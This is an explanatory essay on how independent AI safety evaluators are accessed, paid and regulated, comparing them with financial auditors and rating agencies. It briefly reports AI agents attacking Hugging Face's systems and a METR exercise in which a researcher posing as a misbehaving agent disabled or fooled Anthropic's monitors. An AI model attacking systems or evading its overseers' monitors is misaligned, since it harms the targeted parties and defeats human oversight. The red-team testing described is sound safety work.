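Some critics object that OpenAI's assessors are not embedded enough. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that their access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages, where employees might discuss problems they never put in a formal document.

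Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with bad news may not want the company to know they talked to Apollo, particularly after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October in a dispute that involved contact with METR.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Anthropic had also acknowledged in September that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to start it, but thought it clearly fell short of Altman's promise, and he seems right on both points.

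Other critics worry that evaluators are already too close to developers. Before the October arrangement, SE Gyges argued that METR's social ties to Anthropic's staff would probably disqualify an accountant. Sharing an office for months can only add to such ties, and the freer contact with staff that Von Arx wants would make Gyges's concern more serious.

Developers can also limit access after the work begins. Transluce can request more access during its work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals, which makes an unreasonable refusal embarrassing but is weaker protection than a right to the information. The two organizations also plan a broader assessment in early 2027 and have not settled the details, so Transluce will be writing its first report while it negotiates access for the second.

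The best argument for accepting these problems is that outsiders lack access to some of what needs assessing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside testers used to receive a finished model shortly before release. Testing at that stage couldn't have caught the problems behind OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, in which its AI agents attacked the site's systems, because those problems arose much earlier in development. A company's own use of a model can be dangerous months before the public gets it. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model.

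An experiment at Anthropic supports this argument. A METR researcher spent three weeks there in early 2026, playing a misbehaving AI agent to test whether the company's monitors would detect it. METR reports that the researcher disabled or fooled them with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that the same attack would be very hard for current models because a company can monitor their written reasoning. An outsider without access to the monitors could not have discovered the weakness or the reason it was less alarming than it looked.

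In October METR published a similar three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring. A METR employee ran it with a colleague from Redwood Research, and they also found several new weaknesses. In both cases the developer let evaluators attack a system it relied on and then publish that the attack had worked.

Apollo Research has a commercial interest in embedded evaluation, because it charges developers for its work. But its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in the developer's decisions.

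Apollo's argument shows that embedded evaluators can learn things outsiders can't, but not that they will be able to publish what they learn or will judge the company as strictly after working beside its staff for four months.

### Why the evidence has to be public

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued for much more openness six weeks before the redacted assessment came out. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views. She thinks AI companies' safety claims are mostly too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, so evaluators should spend less effort checking them and more on producing their own evidence, and should publish as much of it as possible. Readers would still have to trust that evaluators weren't lying, but wouldn't have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions.

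Cotra gives three reasons for publishing more detail. Developers mostly learn about each other's safety work from public documents, so more detail would help them copy what works. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain than developers' employees from moving fast, could use it to help set standards. People could also judge the quality of the evaluators' work. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, readers can't easily tell a rigorous investigation from a friendly one, so a developer can choose a friendly evaluator without being found out.

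Cotra's first reason appears to conflict with Anthropic's defence of its redactions. She wants competitors to learn from what evaluators publish, while Anthropic wants to stop them from learning how to build AI faster. Evaluators can sometimes satisfy both. A report on how to catch a misbehaving agent could help every developer's safety team without speeding up anyone's training. This is much harder in a study of what makes AI research faster, because the facts that show the risk may also be commercial secrets.

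Cotra accepts that capacity and intellectual property will always limit what evaluators can share. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident described its methods in an appendix but left out its prompts and code. Even so, she thought a careful reader could interpret the incident about as well as she could. Readers of the November assessment are in a much weaker position, because METR based its conclusions partly on evidence it couldn't show them.

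### Published criticisms that readers can check

Anthropic published a redacted version of its August risk report, so readers can compare much of its reasoning with METR's criticisms and judge whether the argument in the public version rules out misalignment. But they can't check METR's view that the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared, because that view depends partly on examples Anthropic withheld.

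Public benchmarks may provide a partial check on METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as it did before October 2025. If the estimate is right and the trend continues, the scores of Anthropic's released models should also rise about twice as fast. But the company could hold back its best models or release them later, which would make its progress look slower than it was. Benchmark scores also can't show whether AI caused 80% of the acceleration.

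Anthropic could show the same confidential evidence to a second team with no ties to METR. If that team made its own estimate before seeing METR's and the two agreed, readers would have more reason to trust the result. Both teams could still share a bias if they wanted to keep their access.

Nobody outside METR can check whether the unflattering claims it left out of the *Frontier Risk Report* really were minor. OpenAI's new assessors have not yet published findings from their pilots. Transluce's report should list the access it requested and OpenAI's answers, which would let readers see what the company refused to show.

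## Rules meant to protect a tester's independence

The evaluators now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic negotiated their own terms, which either developer could have refused. Company auditors and credit rating agencies work under laws that set some of these terms for everyone. Most of those laws followed a scandal and address only one kind of tie between the auditor or agency and the company it assesses. AI has far fewer such rules, and several are still proposals.

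### A one-year gap for company auditors

After the accounting fraud at Enron, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 206 applies when an auditor takes a top job, such as chief executive or chief financial officer, at a company they audited. Their former firm can't do the company's next audit if they worked on the company's audit in the year before the next one begins. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, extended the rule to other executives who oversee financial reporting.

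Section 206 allows a company to hire its audit manager as finance chief immediately, but the company then has to find another audit firm. Changing auditors is expensive, so the company has a good reason to wait out the one-year period or hire someone else.

Two studies suggest that it can be a problem when auditors take jobs at companies their firm audits. Menon and Williams (2004), in *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals*, found that companies reported larger abnormal accruals if a former partner of their audit firm was an executive or director. Accruals are income and costs that a company records before cash changes hands, and unusually large ones can mean that managers are manipulating profits. Lennox (2005), in *Audit quality and executive officers' affiliations with CPA firms*, found that companies were more likely to get a clean audit opinion if one of their executives had worked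 for the audit firm.

Both studies used data from before the rule, so they can't show whether a one-year gap works, though they do show why Congress might want a gap. A clean opinion could also mean that a former auditor keeps better accounts, although that wouldn't explain the larger accruals. Geiger, North and O'Connell (2005) found little sign that executives hired directly from their company's audit firm manipulated profits more than others did.

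Copying section 206 for AI could let a developer get rid of a strict evaluator by hiring one of its staff. If a developer hired METR's lead tester as its head of safety, the rule would stop METR from assessing that developer for a year. Few organisations could replace METR, whereas a public company can usually find another large accounting firm.

### Re-examining the work of analysts who leave

When an analyst leaves a credit rating agency for a company whose debt the analyst recently helped to rate, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the agency to check whether a conflict of interest influenced the rating and to correct it if necessary. This look-back review generally covers the previous year. Agencies must also report many of these moves to the SEC, which publishes them.

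The European Union requires its rating agencies to review two years of a departing analyst's work. It also bars analysts from taking a key management job at a company within six months of rating it.

Cornaggia and colleagues found that analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they left. A look-back review suits this problem because it can catch a rating that is already too high. A ban on later employment makes the job less attractive but doesn't correct the rating. The main weakness of a look-back is that the agency reviews its own work and may not want to find a mistake.

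Nobody seems to have measured the effect of the look-back rule separately. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, compared corporate bond ratings before and after the Dodd-Frank Act, which includes the rule. Afterwards, agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, and investors learned less from their downgrades. The act also made it easier to sue the agencies, which may have made them more cautious without making them more accurate. The look-back rule could still have helped, since these results reflect the whole act.

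An AI evaluator could do a similar review when a tester leaves for a developer. A colleague could read the saved transcripts and check whether the tester had stopped too early or excused a bad result. Rerunning the tests would be better, but the developer may have withdrawn the model or refuse access.

### California's rule on job offers

California's AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, is the first detailed American law on the independence of AI auditors. From January 2029, anyone who conducts a covered AI audit must be on a state register. A covered audit checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so the law may not apply to a voluntary study of a model's dangers.

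AB 1405 bars people working on an audit from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with the company they are auditing. Auditors also can't assign anyone to the audit who worked for that company in the previous 12 months and had a material role in whatever the audit covers. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the text of the law and its earlier versions.

The law restricts testers' jobs after an audit much less than their jobs before it. A California Legislature analysis of the bill's July 2025 version describes a ban on joining the audited company within 12 months of completing the audit. The final law dropped that ban, so a tester can now apply for a job at the developer days after finishing an audit.

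The original ban would have reduced the incentive to please a future employer, but not removed it. In the earlier example, a softer report was worth $60,000 to a tester because it improved the chance of getting a job at a developer that paid an extra $600,000 over three years. If the ban took away one of those three years, the report would still be worth $40,000. If the tester started a year later but still stayed for three years, the incentive would hardly change.

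AB 1405 has no look-back rule, but it would make one easier to add. Auditors must keep the evidence for their results for at least ten years. They also can't punish employees who report misconduct to the state, which might help if an employee noticed a colleague being lenient with a developer.

### Limits on who may own the tester

The European Union has limited shareholdings in rating agencies since 2013. If a shareholder owns at least 10% of an agency and at least 10% of a company, the agency may not issue new ratings of that company. If the shareholder owns at least 5% of each, the agency must disclose the holdings. An investor who owns 5% of one large agency generally can't own 5% of another. The limits have exceptions for diversified funds.

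These limits would have prevented only part of the problem that Kedia and colleagues found at Moody's. Berkshire Hathaway owned an average of 16.4% of the agency, so the rule would have stopped Moody's from rating companies in which Berkshire owned 10% or more. Davis Selected Advisors owned an average of 6.9%, which would usually have required only disclosure. Nobody seems to have tested whether the limits made ratings in Europe more accurate.

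Percentage limits would work less well for AI, because small stakes in the largest developers are worth so much. Suppose a venture capital firm owns 12% of an evaluator and 3% of a developer worth $500 billion. The European limits wouldn't even require disclosure, although the firm's stake in the developer is worth $15 billion. A limit based on the stake's value would cover this case.

AB 1405 sets no percentage limit but forbids an audit if the auditor has a financial, business or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't by itself count as such an interest. The rule probably excludes an auditor owned by the developer. It could also cover subtler ties, but the auditor would first have to decide for itself whether a tie is serious enough.

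A ban on owning shares is clearer, but it is hard to apply to people who used to work for developers. Tech Policy Press points out that former employees often can't sell their shares until some time after they leave. An evaluator could bar these people from evaluating their former employer, but it would then have to do that work without the testers who know the company best.

### What nonprofit status and merger law can't prevent

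A nonprofit evaluator has no shareholders who could sell it, but its board can sell its software or other assets at a fair price, subject to charity law. Its staff can also leave. California, where METR and several developers are based, does not enforce most contracts that stop employees from joining another company.

Merger law is meant to protect competition, so it protects a tester's independence only when a purchase also threatens competition. American authorities can challenge a purchase that may substantially reduce competition. They might object if a developer bought the only good testing tool and stopped rivals from using it. They would have a much weaker case if there were several similar tools, even if the purchase made one of them less trustworthy.

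Many purchases are also too small to require advance notice to the government, which in 2026 was generally required only for deals worth more than roughly $130 million. Investors had valued Promptfoo at $86 million before OpenAI bought it, although the price OpenAI paid isn't public. The rules also exempt purchases of shares without voting rights, such as Meta's 49% of Scale AI. The authorities can still investigate exempt deals, but they may learn of them late.

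### The proposal to assign rating agencies

Limits on jobs and shares don't address the fee itself. In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a proposal by Al Franken to have a board choose the rating agency for each new structured product, such as a mortgage security. The SEC would have set up the board, with investors in the majority. Issuers would still have paid and could have bought extra ratings, but they could no longer have chosen which agency gave the first one.

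The final Dodd-Frank Act replaced this with a requirement to study the idea. It required the SEC to then create an assignment system if the SEC judged one necessary, using the Senate's version unless the SEC found something better. SEC staff reported in December 2012 and recommended a public discussion, which took place in May 2013. The SEC's new rules for rating agencies in 2014 did not include an assignment system.

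Rating agencies had opposed the plan, and it had problems. Critics thought that investors might treat an assigned rating as government approved, and that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to do it well. The Senate's version tried to solve the second problem by having the board review each agency's accuracy.

A board for AI evaluators would find that review much harder, because it would have no defaults to compare their verdicts with. It could ask a second team to rerun some of the tests, but that would be a better check on the scores than on the verdicts.

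### A pooled fund for AI assessments

The most specific plan for paying AI evaluators is the AI Assessment Fund, which Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed in Tech Policy Press in July 2025. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million by their estimate. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors.

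Pooling would give an evaluator less reason to please any one developer and make it easier to offend one. If five developers contributed equally and one withdrew in anger, the fund would lose 20% of its money, whereas an evaluator paid only by that developer would lose everything. The fund could also stop a developer from commissioning several assessments and publishing only the best, provided the developer couldn't hire other assessors privately.

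Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to start the fund, but the forum belongs to the developers. Developers could also stop contributing unless a law made them pay. The people running the fund would have considerable power over any evaluator that got all its money from it.

Koivula and Tlaie also propose moving assessors to a different company after a set period. Gujarat already had a rule like this, and auditors there still made up readings. Rotation limits how close an assessor gets to one client, but a new assessor may have the same reason to be lenient.

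The fund could pay for the computing that evaluators now get free. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reported that METR's investigation into the attack on Hugging Face used $400,000 worth of tokens, on credits that OpenAI paid for. A $10 million contribution would cover 25 investigations of that size. But the fund can't buy access to an unreleased model if the developer refuses to provide it.

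In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that governments fund evaluators or arrange pooled funding, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Anthropic also proposed that evaluators publish a review of each developer's risk report and judge whether the redactions were appropriate.

### The evaluators' letter of September 2026

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter covers more of the ties between evaluators and developers than any of the laws above. Its five conditions apply to evaluators working inside developers, and several existing agreements don't meet them.

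Under the first condition, on independence, developers shouldn't own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on the findings. The evaluator should have full editorial control and disclose its conflicts. The forum published the letter on 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic probably breaks the rule against other significant business. Sarbanes-Oxley similarly bars auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit.

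Developers should also bring in several evaluators with different expertise, and let them say publicly where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff. These disclosures would help readers most if two teams examined the same risk. So far, OpenAI has mostly given each team a different risk, which covers more risks but allows fewer comparisons.

The third condition is that evaluators should be able to disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, and to speak to the company's board without going through its managers. A developer could redact material only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. The contract for METR's November report was much broader, letting Anthropic redact any non-public information. But even under the letter's terms, Anthropic could have called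 some of the missing evidence critical intellectual property.

The fourth protects evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits meant to punish them and the loss of funding after an unflattering result. It doesn't expressly guarantee that a developer will give a critical evaluator access again. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator who wrote AB 1405, told CalMatters, in an article republished by the Lost Coast Outpost, that evaluators were worried about losing access. She quoted them as saying, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

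Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI falls short of this because Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved.

The letter covers testers who later join a developer, and an evaluator's donors and investors, only through its general duty to disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. Its signatories include the heads of several evaluators, who would get more work if every developer followed it. They also include people with less to gain, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

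The forum's own standard, AEF-1, sets out conditions like these as terms that evaluators can adopt. The letter lists early uses by Transluce, METR and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. METR's was the *Frontier Risk Report*, from which it omitted some unflattering claims, partly to protect its relationships. The standard evidently didn't remove all of the developers' influence over what METR published.

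### Assurance levels

Readers of an evaluation also need to know how much the evaluator could check. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of developers. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and is mostly limited to judging a particular system. At the higher levels, the auditor relies less on trust and examines the whole organisation.

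Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, the best of current practice, as a starting point for all frontier developers, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company's risks. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet do an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4 because the necessary techniques don't exist.

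The levels would make it harder for a developer to present a quick review as a thorough one. They would also help readers judge whether a mild verdict means that the auditor found few problems or saw little of the evidence. But a high level doesn't make an auditor independent. Two auditors could see the same evidence and reach different verdicts because one wants another contract.

Brundage and colleagues propose protections for auditors' independence, including mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that keep developers from shopping for a favorable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Many of the paper's contributors work for evaluators, so they were proposing rules for their own profession.

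Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Sarbanes-Oxley created to inspect the firms that audit American public companies. Some foreign governments refused to let the board inspect firms in their countries. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) found that auditors the board could inspect gave more warnings that a client might fail, and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, than auditors it could not. The countries that refused may have differed in other ways, but this is better evidence than exists for most of these rules. It suggests that outside inspection can help even if the client still pays the auditor.

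### Which laws require an independent evaluator

Alongside AB 1405, California passed SB 813, which creates a system of independent verification organisations to assess AI models. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes the framework as voluntary and says verifiers must remain independent from the companies they assess. The law takes effect in January 2027, and California plans to certify verifiers by 2028.

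The July version was stronger because it would have created a state commission to set safety standards and procedures for suspending auditors with conflicts of interest. Amendments in August removed the commission. BSA, a trade association for software companies, welcomed the change and noted that the new text made clear that developers don't have to hire a verifier. It argued that companies can instead use their own impact assessments and risk management programmes, which may be useful but leave developers to judge themselves.

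An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires major developers to hire an outside auditor every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The version the state legislature passed applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The auditor's report must list the conflicts of interest of everyone involved and explain how the auditor manages them. State officials can read the report, but developers have to publish only a high-level summary, which may leave out the conflicts.

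In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, that would go further. A federal centre would license verifiers, set rules on their conflicts of interest and revoke the licences of those that broke the law. Large developers would have to hire a licensed verifier twice a year and give it unredacted material.

California may also strengthen its rules. Newsom asked a group of experts to report in November on whether to require embedded evaluators. In December, Washenko (2026) reported in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that the proposed Assure Act would require them and would extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to the development of models.

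The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they have made a real effort to find a qualified evaluator and failed.

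Under the laws in Illinois and California and the European code, the developer chooses its evaluator and generally pays it. These rules rely mostly on disclosure and bans on the most obvious conflicts of interest. The Gujarat trial changed who chose the auditors, how they were paid and who checked their work, so its success is only weak evidence that these lighter rules will help.

### The cost of keeping evaluators at a distance

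Strict rules could leave too few evaluators. Business groups told California's lawmakers that the supply of AI auditors was "virtually non-existent". The groups opposed an audit law, but the European exception for developers that can't find an evaluator suggests that regulators shared their worry. Suppose ten organisations can test an advanced model, but four sell the developer other services and three more get most of their income from it. A law that excluded all seven would leave three. If those three used the same methods and assessed every developer, they could all miss the same danger.

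Cooling-off periods also waste expertise. Someone who has just left a developer knows how its current systems work, and much of that knowledge could be out of date after a year. California's version reduces this loss because it bars people only from auditing their former employer, and only on subjects they worked on. A former Google researcher could start auditing OpenAI immediately. A longer or broader ban would protect independence better but waste more expertise.

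A ban on joining developers would also make evaluators less attractive places to work. In the example above, a one-year wait could cost a tester $200,000 in extra pay. The evaluator would have to offer more money or recruit people who care less about it. A ban could also reduce testers' effort. Kempf found that better job prospects made rating analysts more accurate, and some testers may likewise work harder because they hope to impress a developer.

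Keeping evaluators at a distance can also mean that they understand less. Naiker and Sharma (2009), in *Former Audit Partners on the Audit Committee and Internal Control Deficiencies*, found that companies had fewer weaknesses in their financial controls when a former audit partner sat on the board committee that oversees the audit. This was true even when the partner came from the company's own audit firm, the people a cooling-off rule would keep away. Well-run companies may be more likely to appoint former audit partners, so the partners may not account for the whole difference.

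Independence rules also can't fix a badly designed test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that measure what they are supposed to. An evaluator with no ties to a developer could choose the wrong tasks and miss a serious danger. The METR researcher who spent three weeks at Anthropic found weaknesses in its monitoring that no outsider could have found, and a rule against such visits would have left them undiscovered for longer.
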